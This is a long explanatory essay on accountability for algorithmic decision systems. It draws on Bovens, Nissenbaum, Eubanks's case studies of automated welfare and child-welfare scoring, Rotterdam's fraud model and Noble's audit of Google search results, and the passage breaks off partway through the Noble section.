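# Accountability for AI: what critical scholars ask for beyond measuring bias and listing harms

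## What accountability means and why a finding of bias does not amount to it

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer when a computer system that sorts, scores or advises people wrongs them. Governments and companies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, which families to investigate and which benefit claims to hold back. Much of the research on AI accountability either measures bias or identifies harms. Measuring bias means comparing a system's outputs or errors across groups, such as races or sexes. Identifying harms means listing and classifying the ways a system has hurt or could hurt people.

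Critical scholars explain the effects of technology through the history, institutions and distribution of power around it. Among the best known are Virginia Eubanks, who studied automated welfare in the United States, Safiya Noble, who studied how search engines represent Black women, and Ruha Benjamin, who writes about racism and technology. They see measuring bias and identifying harms as a narrow part of accountability, which also means asking whether a system should exist, who must answer for it and to whom, and what happens when it causes harm. Whether they are right depends largely on how accountability is defined.

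### An actor, a forum and the chance of consequences

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered landowners to declare what they held, and his agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens recalls this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because the relationship has since reversed, with citizens now calling the authorities to account. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits that were hard to identify precisely. Part of the difficulty was that people used the word for transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government generally, a meaning too broad to establish whether a given official is accountable.

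He therefore proposed a narrow definition, which AI researchers have widely adopted. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whatever body or public the actor must answer to, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, the press or an organised community.

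Bovens does not count publishing documents as accountability, because no particular forum need ever examine them. He also excludes consulting the public beforehand, since nobody in a consultation has to justify what they did. He classes this as participation, which he thinks is valuable but wants to study separately. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens requires that a sanction be possible, because otherwise the actor merely hands over information, but he prefers the looser word "consequences". Ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without any formal power to punish, and an official who has to explain a failure in front of television cameras has already faced a consequence.

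In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits office buys software that flags claimants for a fraud check. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, and the firm that wrote the software is the developer. When the software flags a claimant, the office stops her payments until she has sent in bank statements and explained them to a caseworker, who may not believe her. This meets every part of Bovens's definition. The claimant is the actor, who must explain herself and may lose her income, and the office is the forum, which questions and judges her. Holding the office to account requires the same relationship in reverse, which is much harder to set up because the office has the records, the lawyers and the money.

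Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum, and the office could face all of them. It answers politically to a minister and through the minister to parliament, legally to the courts, and administratively to auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen. Its professional staff answer to their professions. Claimants' groups and charities make up the fifth kind, which he calls social accountability. He leaves open whether this fully counts as accountability, since such groups often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction. These groups are the forum closest to the people the software makes decisions about, but they are usually the weakest. The forums also have different concerns. A court will ask whether the office had the legal power to stop a payment, while an auditor will ask whether the checks recover more than they cost.

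### What a bias figure and a list of harms supply

Suppose a researcher obtains the office's data and finds that the software flags 12 per cent of honest claimants born abroad and 6 per cent of honest claimants born in the country. Each percentage is a false positive rate, meaning the share of a group's honest claimants who are wrongly flagged. The finding is very valuable because it gives a forum something definite to ask about, and because no claimant could have reached it from her own case, since a single wrong flag looks like bad luck.

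In Bovens's terms, though, the figure belongs to the information stage. It does not show who chose to score claimants for fraud, who accepted this rate of error, or what reasons they had, and nobody has to reply to it. Somebody still has to decide whether wrongly flagging 12 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of the other is unlawful, unjust or tolerable, and the figure alone does not help the claimants who lost their payments. Equal error rates would not settle the matter either. The developer could adjust the software until it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of both groups, which would remove the disparity but cause more honest people to lose their payments than before.

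A list of harms describes what could go wrong, such as wrongful stops, rent arrears, caseworkers who defer to the score, and leaked bank statements. It can cover damage that no one has thought to measure, and the office can draw it up before the software has affected anyone. But like a finding of bias, it does not make the office accountable, since the office can foresee every harm on the list and still owe nobody an explanation when one occurs. Some lists go part of the way towards accountability. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by the stage at which each arises, from the collection of training data to use in a clinic or court, in order to work out where accountability should attach.

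The same review covers 122 studies of accountability for language models from January 2022 to March 2026, and it suggests that the field is lopsided. In the technical studies, researchers measure bias and hallucination (fluent statements without support), but in the governance studies they measure neither human oversight nor redress. Chaturvedi and colleagues also found writers using "accountability" interchangeably with transparency, explainability or liability, much the same confusion that Bovens had found in Brussels nearly twenty years earlier. The review does not cover the older literature on scoring software like that of the benefits office, so it cannot show that the imbalance is general.

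In English, "account" has two meanings, which makes it easy to confuse a finding of bias with accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Andreas Schedler, separates the financial account, detailed information that someone prepares to a set standard, from the narrative account, in which people explain or excuse their behaviour. A bias figure is an account in the financial sense, but the claimant whose payments stopped wants a narrative account as well.

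Measuring bias and holding an organisation to account require different records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did in each case, from records *about* it, such as who commissioned it, what tests it went through and how the organisation trained its staff. A researcher can calculate error rates from the logs if someone has also established which flags were wrong. A forum needs records about the system to ask why the office bought it. Gathering more of either kind has drawbacks. The paper's survey of 100 practitioners found tensions between what organisations wanted from records and what outside bodies wanted, and found that employees resisted the record-keeping that accountability rules imposed on them.

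Defenders of measurement can fairly reply that a conscientious office may read the figure and repair its software without a forum. This is a gain on Bovens's terms too, since he counts learning as one of the three purposes of accountability, along with democratic control and the prevention of abuse of power. But it depends on the office's good will, and the other two purposes exist for offices that lack it.

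### Why it is hard to find someone who must answer

A forum with full powers may still find nobody to question. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers create. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if their action caused it and was faulty. Accountable people step forward to answer for such harms, and she worried that fewer and fewer would do so in a society run on computers. The barriers also fit cases from well before machine learning. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, applies them to a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

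*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Nissenbaum, reconsiders each of the four barriers now that much software learns its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier the problem of many hands. Groups of people produce software, so the two conditions of blame, fault and causing the harm, can apply to different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the programmer or designer is typically at fault, while the user sets off the harm. In the benefits office, the caseworker stops the payment, but an engineer she has never met chose the data. Machine learning involves even more people. One team frames the task, others collect data, train the model and monitor it in use, and all of them may build on general-purpose models and toolkits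 that a large technology company released for anyone to adapt. If a borrowed model goes wrong in a specialised use, its maker may have failed to state its limits, or the borrower may have failed to check them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet. A forum can also avoid the difficulty, which Bovens had observed in large bureaucracies, by holding the organisation as a whole to account and leaving it to sort out who did what.

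Another barrier is that programmers treat "bugs" as an inevitable hazard of large systems, and therefore as nobody's fault. In 1996 one could often show that this was an excuse, but it is more plausible now because a statistical model makes errors even when it works as intended. The 2022 paper gives the example of a model that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, whose developers can call any missed tumour an expected error. At the same accuracy, the benefits software would misjudge 6,000 of every 100,000 claimants, and the office could call each of those mistakes expected.

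Because software now does a job for which a human official used to answer, people easily blame the software when the job goes badly, although it can no more bear blame than a bullet can (Nissenbaum's comparison). Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts responsibility from the owners and operators to the technology. They also show how a developer can switch between two excuses. If someone complains about an individual error, the developer can say that the model is performing within its guaranteed margin, and if the complainant rejects that, the developer can call the error a bug. But people chose that margin and could have chosen another. *Follow the Norm* (2026) still counts such misplaced blame among the obstacles to accountability, and adds that as AI systems come to seem more human, users more readily treat them as persons who could answer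 for themselves.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of use. With machine learning, they have also cited trade secrets to keep independent auditors out and shifted blame to users. For example, accidents with Tesla's driver-assistance system raised the question of whether drivers had misused it. Liability, which means compensating the victim, would help here, but Nissenbaum advised keeping it distinct from accountability, which means explaining what happened. The firm behind the benefits software could compensate every claimant it had wronged without explaining how the score worked.

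Given this history, bias research deserves more credit than its critics usually give it. The field came to expect people who build models to look for unfair discrimination and correct it, when computer scientists could have dismissed unequal error rates as bugs or as inherent to statistics. Cooper and colleagues treat this as proof that the barriers can be overcome. Yet they also describe a company using measurement to deflect criticism. When journalists reported racial bias in a criminal risk score sold by Northpointe, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another, and pointed to a measure on which its product showed no bias.

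The paper combines Nissenbaum's moral question with Bovens's institutional one. Under its proposal, any arrangement has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and people harmed by a blameworthy act almost always deserve a place in the forum. Bovens's definition does not guarantee them one, so a parliamentary committee can satisfy it without ever hearing a claimant. Bias figures make it harder to decide who belongs in the forum, because a rate describes a group, while the harm falls on particular people. The office might owe an explanation to every honest claimant born abroad, since all of them ran the higher risk, or only to the 12 per cent whom it wrongly flagged. The paper raises this difficulty but does not resolve it.

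### Improving systems and refusing them

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, thinks the dispute over whether to reform or restrict algorithms is fundamentally about whom developers answer to. In *Odd Numbers*, an essay in the online magazine Real Life, he argues that developers who answer to engineers will hear requests for more data and smaller disparities, while those who answer to the public must expect people to ask what limits a tool should have and whether anyone should develop it at all. He extends the criticism to his own 2016 talk about Uber, which concentrated on fair procedures for rating and removing drivers and passed over how far an employer may watch its workers and how large a cut of the fare the company should take.

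*The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the LPE Project in 2019, draws a distinction that others have since found useful between two waves of research and advocacy. People in the first wave try to improve existing systems, while those in the second ask whether anyone should use these systems and, if so, who gets to govern them. When facial recognition fails on minority faces, first-wave researchers try to make it work equally well on everyone. Second-wave critics ask whether that is a sensible goal for a tool that police and governments often use for oppression. With mental health apps, first-wave researchers check that the training material covers diverse accents and ways of speaking, and second-wave critics ask whether cheap software is displacing trained therapists. In lending, first-wave researchers work to remove bias from credit scores, while second-wave critics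 point to Kenya, where small loans through mobile apps have cost borrowers as much as 100 per cent a year.

Pasquale calls both waves essential and does not rank them. In his view, the first has found and corrected clear faults and made the public aware of them, and the second has slowed deployment enough to give reformers time to work. He offers this as his impression, without evidence that any particular deployment slowed down. He also expects the two waves to conflict. A reformer who wants better recognition of minority faces may need to add more of them to the database, which an opponent of facial recognition will resist. In the benefits office, first-wave reformers would bring the 12 per cent down to 6 or lower, and second-wave reformers would ask why the office starts by giving claimants a fraud score.

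Some of this fits poorly with Bovens's view that accountability concerns past conduct. On his terms, a debate about whether to build a system is policy-making. The difference matters less than it seems, because the decision to buy the software is itself conduct, and a forum can demand reasons for it. Bovens also accepts that a parliament may make ministers justify their position before they negotiate, and that officials act differently now if they expect hard questions later.

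### What is missing, and where the work begins

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Andrew Kun (2025) describes how far practice falls short of accountability. He reduces accountability to a request for information, a discussion and a sanction, and adds an update to the system because the aim is better conduct in future. He writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun sometimes writes as though a forum could question and punish the AI itself, a habit Cooper and colleagues warn against, but in the mechanism he proposes, the forum questions a responsible party.

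Kun finds gaps at every point. People don't agree on the rules for AI because they don't agree on the values behind them, and the power to enforce any rules is weak. Researchers have studied the debate between actor and forum least. Kun's example of accountability done well is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates by algorithm. Outside researchers checked, among other things, whether the company tested its models properly for unequal selection rates. The company cooperated and passed, but on Kun's own diagram even this audit skipped the debate stage, and the only sanction was publication of the results.

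His bad example, the Houston school district, resembles the benefits office. The district used proprietary software to score teachers based on their pupils' test results, and used the scores in decisions on dismissal and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated a score. After about a decade, the teachers won in court and the district stopped using the software.

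Kun discusses Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, who favour "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without asking permission and customers hold them to account by complaining or going elsewhere. Kun answers that AI can do too much damage too quickly for that, and likens the approach to a king telling his barons that they are free to leave England. A simpler objection is that, for systems like the one in the benefits office, the customer is the office, and the claimant has nowhere else to go.

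The order of the tasks depends on what each one requires. Finding out what a system does to people comes first, because a forum that starts from the deployer's description will tend to ask the deployer's questions. Tracing the damage to history and ownership then helps to decide who should count among the actors. The questions of whether the system should exist and what it should aim at come before any refinement, because an office that has spent a year improving a fraud score is unlikely to ask whether it needs one. If the system should exist, the next step is to list possible harms, so that researchers know what to look for when they measure bias. Audits can then put the measurements before a forum, where affected people need a say that counts. Consequences and redress come late because a court or regulator can act only on conduct that somebody has established and judged, though in practice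 the process often starts there, with a lawsuit or a scandal. The people who fund and build AI also matter, because their choices determine what a deployer such as a benefits office can buy.

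## Finding out what a system does to people: Eubanks on automated welfare

For her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks visited people in three places where officials had automated part of the welfare system, and asked what had happened to them. She also interviewed caseworkers and administrators, read the documents behind each system and traced American poor relief back to the seventeenth century. According to *Let them eat data*, Socialist Worker's review of the book, many of the staff she met were experienced but only partly understood the automated process they now worked under. In an interview for NPR's *'Automating Inequality'*, Eubanks said she had gone to the families because the systems looked "really different" to them than to data scientists and administrators, and because she was not hearing their voices in the debate on algorithmic accountability.

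This method can reveal things that comparing error rates misses, because that comparison relies on the agency's records and usually uses the agency's definition of a mistake.

### Indiana: a missed appointment becomes a refusal

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, called the state's welfare agency a "monstrous bureaucracy", and the state hired IBM to modernise it. Online forms and regional call centres replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers, and all existing recipients had to resubmit their paperwork. In *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, a review of Eubanks's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Stephanie Wykstra (2018) reports that inexperienced call-centre workers burst into tears because they could not answer callers' questions, and that applicants laboriously faxed documents that then disappeared. One woman who lost her benefits could not get insulin for seven months.

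In the autumn of 2008 Omega Young received a letter giving her an appointment to recertify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. She was in hospital with ovarian cancer and phoned her local office to say she could not make it. The state cut off her benefits anyway, citing "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication or her rent, and she lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal and the state restored all her benefits.

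To compare wrongful denials across groups, an analyst would first need to know which denials were wrongful. Indiana's records would have been a poor guide, since they listed Young as having failed to cooperate, and a case like hers would have stayed that way unless the claimant appealed and won. Eubanks could see how the mistake arose by talking to claimants. The state treated a problem with the paperwork as the claimant's choice, and it had removed the caseworkers who might have recognized the mistake. Eubanks suspects that one of the aims was to break the relationship between caseworkers and families. She told NPR that the governor kept returning to a single case in which two caseworkers had colluded with recipients to take about $8,000.

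In the first three years Indiana issued a million denials, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. Some of those denials were correct, and the recession that began in this period probably brought in more applications. But a recession should also put more people on benefits, and the number receiving them in Indiana fell sharply. Many of the people who lost out were eligible.

The state sued IBM for breach of contract in 2010, and in 2017 a court awarded the state $78 million, which IBM appealed. The company therefore had to answer to its customer, while Young's only forum was the benefits appeal.

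### Los Angeles: ranking people for housing that is not there

In 2013 Los Angeles adopted a system that scores homeless people by need. People answer a survey about mental health crises, drug use and the risk of self-harm, and give their name, date of birth and social security number. A higher score means a person is more likely to need emergency medical or mental health care. A second algorithm then matches people with housing they may qualify for. Wykstra thinks this may well be better than the haphazard arrangement it replaced, which sometimes favoured the people who were coping best.

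When Eubanks was writing, though, Los Angeles had about 58,000 homeless people, three quarters of them without any shelter. She quotes a public interest lawyer, Gary Blasi: "Homelessness is not a systems engineering problem, it's a carpentry problem." Even if the scores had been perfectly accurate, and equally so for every race, many people would still have described the worst moments of their lives to a stranger and got nothing in return. Their answers would also have stayed on file for years, and Eubanks feared that the police might use them to treat homeless people as criminals.

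### Allegheny County: scoring families

Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have consulted a computer-generated score before deciding whether to investigate a report of child neglect. State law requires them to investigate every report of abuse, so the score matters only for reports they can choose not to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses records of the family's dealings with child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county services to produce a score from 1 to 20. Most families who score above 17 are investigated unless a supervisor decides otherwise. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years.

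The county had done more than most to respond to its critics. It held community meetings, commissioned an ethics review and outside evaluations, and published a list of the tool's variables. Eubanks calls the tool the "best-case scenario" for prediction in child welfare, and also "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen".

Eubanks worries partly about whose lives the data cover. The tool can use records of the help parents get from public services, but not of the help they pay for privately. Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis office, told her, "We definitely oversample the poor", but thought the data could still help protect children. Eubanks concluded that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting", a line that a critic of the tool quoted in a letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018).

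Eubanks also objects to what the tool predicts. Verified abuse is too rare to predict with reasonable accuracy, so the developers' original version predicted two measurable stand-ins, or proxies: a child's removal from home and another call to the hotline about the same child. Both depend on what other people decide to do. She told NPR that callers report Black and biracial families three and a half times more often than white families, a pattern that a model trained to predict calls will learn.

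Error rates cannot capture this, because an analyst counts a prediction as correct when the predicted event follows. If a neighbour phones again about a family with a high score, the score counts as correct, whether or not anyone has harmed the child. Families also have difficulty objecting, because the county does not let parents or their lawyers know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

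### The poorhouse by other means

Although the three systems do different jobs, Eubanks sees them as parts of one institution, which she calls the digital poorhouse. The first American poorhouse opened in Boston in 1662, and by the nineteenth century they were common. They took in destitute adults, abandoned children and old or disabled people with nowhere else to go, and many inmates suffered neglect and abuse. In the twentieth century, new rules confined large numbers of people of colour and unmarried mothers to meagre and punitive forms of relief. In the mid-1970s, officials introduced electronic databases just as politicians began to cut benefits. The share of Americans below the poverty line who received federal aid fell from nearly half in 1973 to 30 per cent ten years later.

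The timing does not show that the databases caused the fall, since legislators can cut benefits without databases. Eubanks's claim is more convincing as an account of how officials justify what they do. If they can present turning people away as efficiency or accurate assessment, nobody has to defend the shortage. She fears that governments use these systems as "a kind of empathy override".

Indiana fits this well, because the governor was openly campaigning against welfare waste. Los Angeles fits partly, because its residents had agreed to pay somewhat more to house people, but not nearly enough. Allegheny County fits least well, because it rations investigations, which most parents don't want. Its system resembles the poorhouse in that people who ask for help come under scrutiny.

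### The dispute over the Allegheny tool

Wykstra's main complaint about the book is that Eubanks spends little time separating what the technology did from what people did. She also could not tell whether Eubanks would accept the Allegheny County tool if evidence showed it was fairer and more accurate than unaided staff, or would oppose using any algorithm there, however well designed. Wykstra reads Eubanks as arguing instead that dividing up inadequate help more efficiently is no substitute for adequate help. This seems right for Indiana and Los Angeles, but it leaves open whether the Allegheny tool does harm.

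In January 2018 the county's human services department replied on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, complaining of "numerous inaccuracies". It said that before the tool, staff had to search the records by hand and had no standard way of weighing what they found. An analysis showed that they had dismissed 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. The ethicists whom the county had hired argued that, given the tool's accuracy, not using it would itself raise significant ethical issues, and the department agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

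The county denied that a high score automatically triggers an investigation. Eubanks (2018) replied in a public statement that a process which goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it is automatic enough. She took the county's figures as an admission that receiving public services raised the score of 55 per cent of families. The county also acknowledged that staff had thrown out 30 per cent of the cases in the highest-risk class, which to her suggested an unacceptable rate of error.

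This last figure is very close to the county's 27 per cent, but the county treats the high-risk cases that staff dismissed before 2016 as human mistakes, while Eubanks treats those dismissed afterwards as the tool's mistakes. Both figures measure only how often staff disagreed with the score.

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, who had better data than earlier researchers, examined what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis using corrected records from the county. If the county had investigated every child the score rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children. Staff who could see the scores investigated 50.2 per cent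 of Black children and 43.1 per cent of white children, which closed more than half of the gap.

That supports Eubanks's suspicion of the score, but it is less damaging to the county than it looks, because nobody proposed to run the tool without staff and the size of the gap depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff. In the narrower group for which investigation was the default, the figures were 32.5 and 20.8 per cent. Before the tool arrived, staff had investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, so in these data the tool changed very little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, likewise found that the investigation rate fell only slightly for Black children and rose only slightly for white children. They also studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that staff were less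 likely to follow those scores.

Correcting the records reversed one result. The score alone had been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but was now 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer concluded that either was better. They also doubted that the comparison was fair, because it measured accuracy at predicting what the tool predicts, while staff were trying to judge something else.

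Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) provide the best evidence in the county's favour in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-scoring families. For removals from home, they added a control group of abuse reports, which staff must always investigate, and found that the racial gap shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. That estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require.

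Two of these three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. Their results are also more mixed than the headline figures. The overall gap in investigations dropped sharply in the year the tool arrived and then widened again, though the improvement lasted among the highest scores. The pattern of missed cases suggests that the tool narrowed the gap partly by adding high-risk white families to the pool of families investigated, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families are investigated.

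Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured unnecessary investigations, defined as those after which no child was removed from home within six months. As a share of all reports, these fell from 42.8 to 41.2 per cent for Black children and from 37.0 to 35.6 per cent for white children, although they rose among the highest scores. They call this a false positive rate, but it is a share of all reports, whereas the rate for the benefits office was a share of honest claimants only. The evaluation also again uses removal as a proxy for maltreatment, so Eubanks's objection to the tool's proxy applies here too.

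Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided that difficulty by using hospital records. In their randomised trial in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681, child protection teams could consult a similar tool, from the same group of developers, for some reported families but not others. Where teams could see the score, children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, even though the teams investigated no more families overall. With the score, teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but only 4 per cent of the children in the sample were Black. The Colorado tool had no default, so the result does not transfer directly to Allegheny County, where Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the default.

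Together, these studies make it hard to argue that the tool has widened racial gaps in practice. But they compare races, and Eubanks's central charge was about poverty. Grimon and Mills come closest to testing that charge. In their simulations, following the score alone would have subjected low-income and Hispanic children to disproportionate investigation, and the staff's judgement guarded against this. The result gives some support to both Eubanks's view of the score and the county's insistence on keeping people in charge.

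In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. They did not object to the tool in principle. If staff elsewhere behave in the same way, both the hopes and the fears about such scores may be exaggerated, at least where no default pushes staff towards an investigation.

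In 2018 Eubanks complained that the county and its developers refused to release the model's weights, which determine how much each variable counts. By 2021 the county was willing to give them to outside auditors. Gerchick and colleagues (2023) used them in *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to show that apparently technical choices were policy decisions. For example, the developers had described their threshold for keeping a variable in the model as "rather arbitrary", though it could determine whether a family's mental health history counted against them.

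Their clearest example is how the model labels households. It scores each child separately, but staff see a single result based on the highest score in the home. If a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and has a teenage sibling who scores 18, the whole family is labelled high-risk. This rule labels 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The auditors also criticised the use of jail and behavioural health records, and of facts about the past that families cannot change, however well the parents now behave. In a summary for a general audience, the ACLU of Florida added that a different design could have been less discriminatory without meaningful loss of accuracy. The auditors twice asked the county for comment and received none.

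The county still uses the tool in 2026. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as estimating the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model actually predicts removal by a court, a proxy for harm that the public description no longer mentions. Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly over concerns about race. Whether an investigation does a family more good than harm is still unsettled. Grimon and Mills read their hospital results as indirect evidence that well-targeted investigations reduce maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they do not know the costs and benefits, though Rittenhouse is studying how investigations affect children at the high-risk threshold. Finding out what an investigation is like for parents would require asking them, because hospital records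 don't show it.

### Rotterdam: reading the categories before use

The benefits office with a fraud score has a real counterpart in Rotterdam. From 2018 until about 2021, the Dutch city scored welfare recipients with a model the consulting firm Accenture built from records of known fraud. The model used 315 variables, including caseworkers' impressions of how well a person copes with pressure, and the city selected people with roughly the top 10 per cent of scores for investigation. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and ran test cases through it. It gave a migrant mother short of money one of the highest risk scores, and a higher one still if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The journalists concluded from the city's own audit documents that the model did little better than random selection.

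Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have foreseen this without running the model. They trace whom the Dutch welfare system has historically distrusted, then read the list of variables with that history in mind. The system developed around the male breadwinner and his family. In the 1970s, publicly funded researchers linked Surinamese and Antillean family life with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Later reforms tied benefits to efforts to find work, and politicians publicly worried that migrants were failing to integrate.

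Much of this reappears in the list. On a scale where the most important variable, age, scores 100, the time a person had spent under a Dutch-language requirement scored 15, a mother's age at the birth of her first child 11, the number of children nearly 11 and being a woman nearly 10. Van Schie and colleagues found almost nothing in the list that bore directly on fraud, such as how much money a person received or whether they met the conditions for it. In 2021 the city removed sex and language from the list but kept age at first childbirth, which identifies mothers almost as well.

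The argument benefits from hindsight, because the journalists had published their findings before the chapter appeared, and a reader who knows them can easily pick out the telling variables among 315. Importance scores also don't show direction, so the list alone would not have shown whether being a woman raised or lowered the risk. A fairer trial would be for historians to write down their predictions for a new model before anyone tests it. Still, the method takes little effort, and officials can use it before there are results to measure, when changing course is easiest. Officials can also measure a model's effects before full use, as Amsterdam did with its own fraud model, Smart Check, but they need a working model and people to try it on.

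Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch government systems with discriminatory features, from a map of neighbourhood "liveability" to the scoring of visa applications. Most of them relied in some way on migration background or nationality. This history makes shared assumptions about who deserves support a likelier cause than separate programming mistakes, and deleting a variable leaves those assumptions in place.

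### Doing the fieldwork, and what chosen cases cannot show

A researcher repeating this kind of study should begin with the people the system affects and look for them in several places. Legal aid lawyers and campaigners know people whom a system has wronged, but they are less likely to know those who got their money without trouble, or who gave up and never complained. The letters people kept are as useful as their memories. For example, a researcher can trace the words "failure to cooperate" on a notice back through the call centre's instructions and the contract with the supplier.

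Caseworkers may not use a score the way they say they do, so recordings of their meetings, where an agency allows them, are better evidence than interviews. But under their agreement with Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues cannot share their transcripts and must destroy the data at the end, so outsiders cannot check their interpretation. The researcher should also ask for the score's variables and weights, and should show the agency the findings before publishing. Stapleton and colleagues learned only after writing their first paper that one of the identifiers they had used could confuse one child with another.

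Even very good fieldwork in three places cannot show how common a problem is. Eubanks chose her cases to hear from people the systems had hurt, and she knew she could have found three that worked. She has praised mRelief, a Chicago service that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for and claim them. Scandals such as Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against benefit claimants, attract more researchers than systems that work without incident. To estimate how often automation goes wrong, researchers would have to sample systems without knowing how each had turned out.

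Interviews are also weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Young's old caseworker might have lost her papers too, and Eubanks accepts that caseworkers discriminated against Black and brown families for decades before this software existed. Measuring the software's effect takes a comparison over time or a randomised trial, like those in Pennsylvania and Colorado. But a single well-documented case shows that a state can cut off a woman's benefits for failing to cooperate while she is in hospital, and a legislator who has read it can ask the agency how many other people lost benefits for the same stated reason.

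## Tracing racism to history and ownership: Noble and Benjamin

Fieldwork like Eubanks's shows what a system did to particular people. It is less good at explaining why systems built by different companies for different purposes so often harm the same groups, or who profits from leaving them unchanged. Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin look for the explanation in the history of American racism and in who owns the technology. Noble, who moved into information science after more than a decade in advertising and marketing, studied mainly Google. Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, writes about technologies ranging from colour film to ankle monitors.

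### What Google returned for "black girls"

In 2009, Noble googled "black girls" at a friend's suggestion and got pornographic results. Two years later, she searched for the same words while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and pornography came up again. Her query had nothing to do with sex, and she had read a great deal of Black feminist work on the same laptop. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Noble reproduces results pages from 2011 to 2015 and interprets them in light of how American media have historically portrayed Black women.

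Her description of the page as "filled with porn" is a little too strong. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, reports that in her 2013 audit five of the top ten results were sexualised or pornographic and three were blogs about the lives of Black women and girls. Those are still remarkable results for a query that a ten-year-old might type.

In January 2013, Google's suggestions for completing "why are black women so" included "angry", "loud", "mean" and "lazy". In 2015 Noble, by then a professor, searched for images of "professor style" while logged in and found nobody who looked like her. In an extract from the book in Time, she writes that her 2013 searches for Asian, Latina and white girls also produced sexualised or commercial results, so sexism accounts for part of what she found.

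Noble chose a handful of searches and read the results closely, as a critic might read an advertisement. This method is suited to studying what a results page means to the people it depicts, but it cannot show how often Google returned such pages.

### Advertising, libraries and the word "oppression"

Noble's explanation starts with how Google ranked pages. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, modelled their original method, PageRank, on citation analysis, which judges a scholarly work by how many others cite it. PageRank counts a link to a web page roughly as a vote for it. But scholars have to pass peer review before others can cite them, whereas anyone can publish a web page and link to it. Companies soon learned to arrange links and wording to push their clients up the rankings. This trade, called search engine optimisation, is now worth billions of dollars. Because the pornography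 industry had money and many sites, it could dominate the results for "black girls" far more easily than Black girls could.

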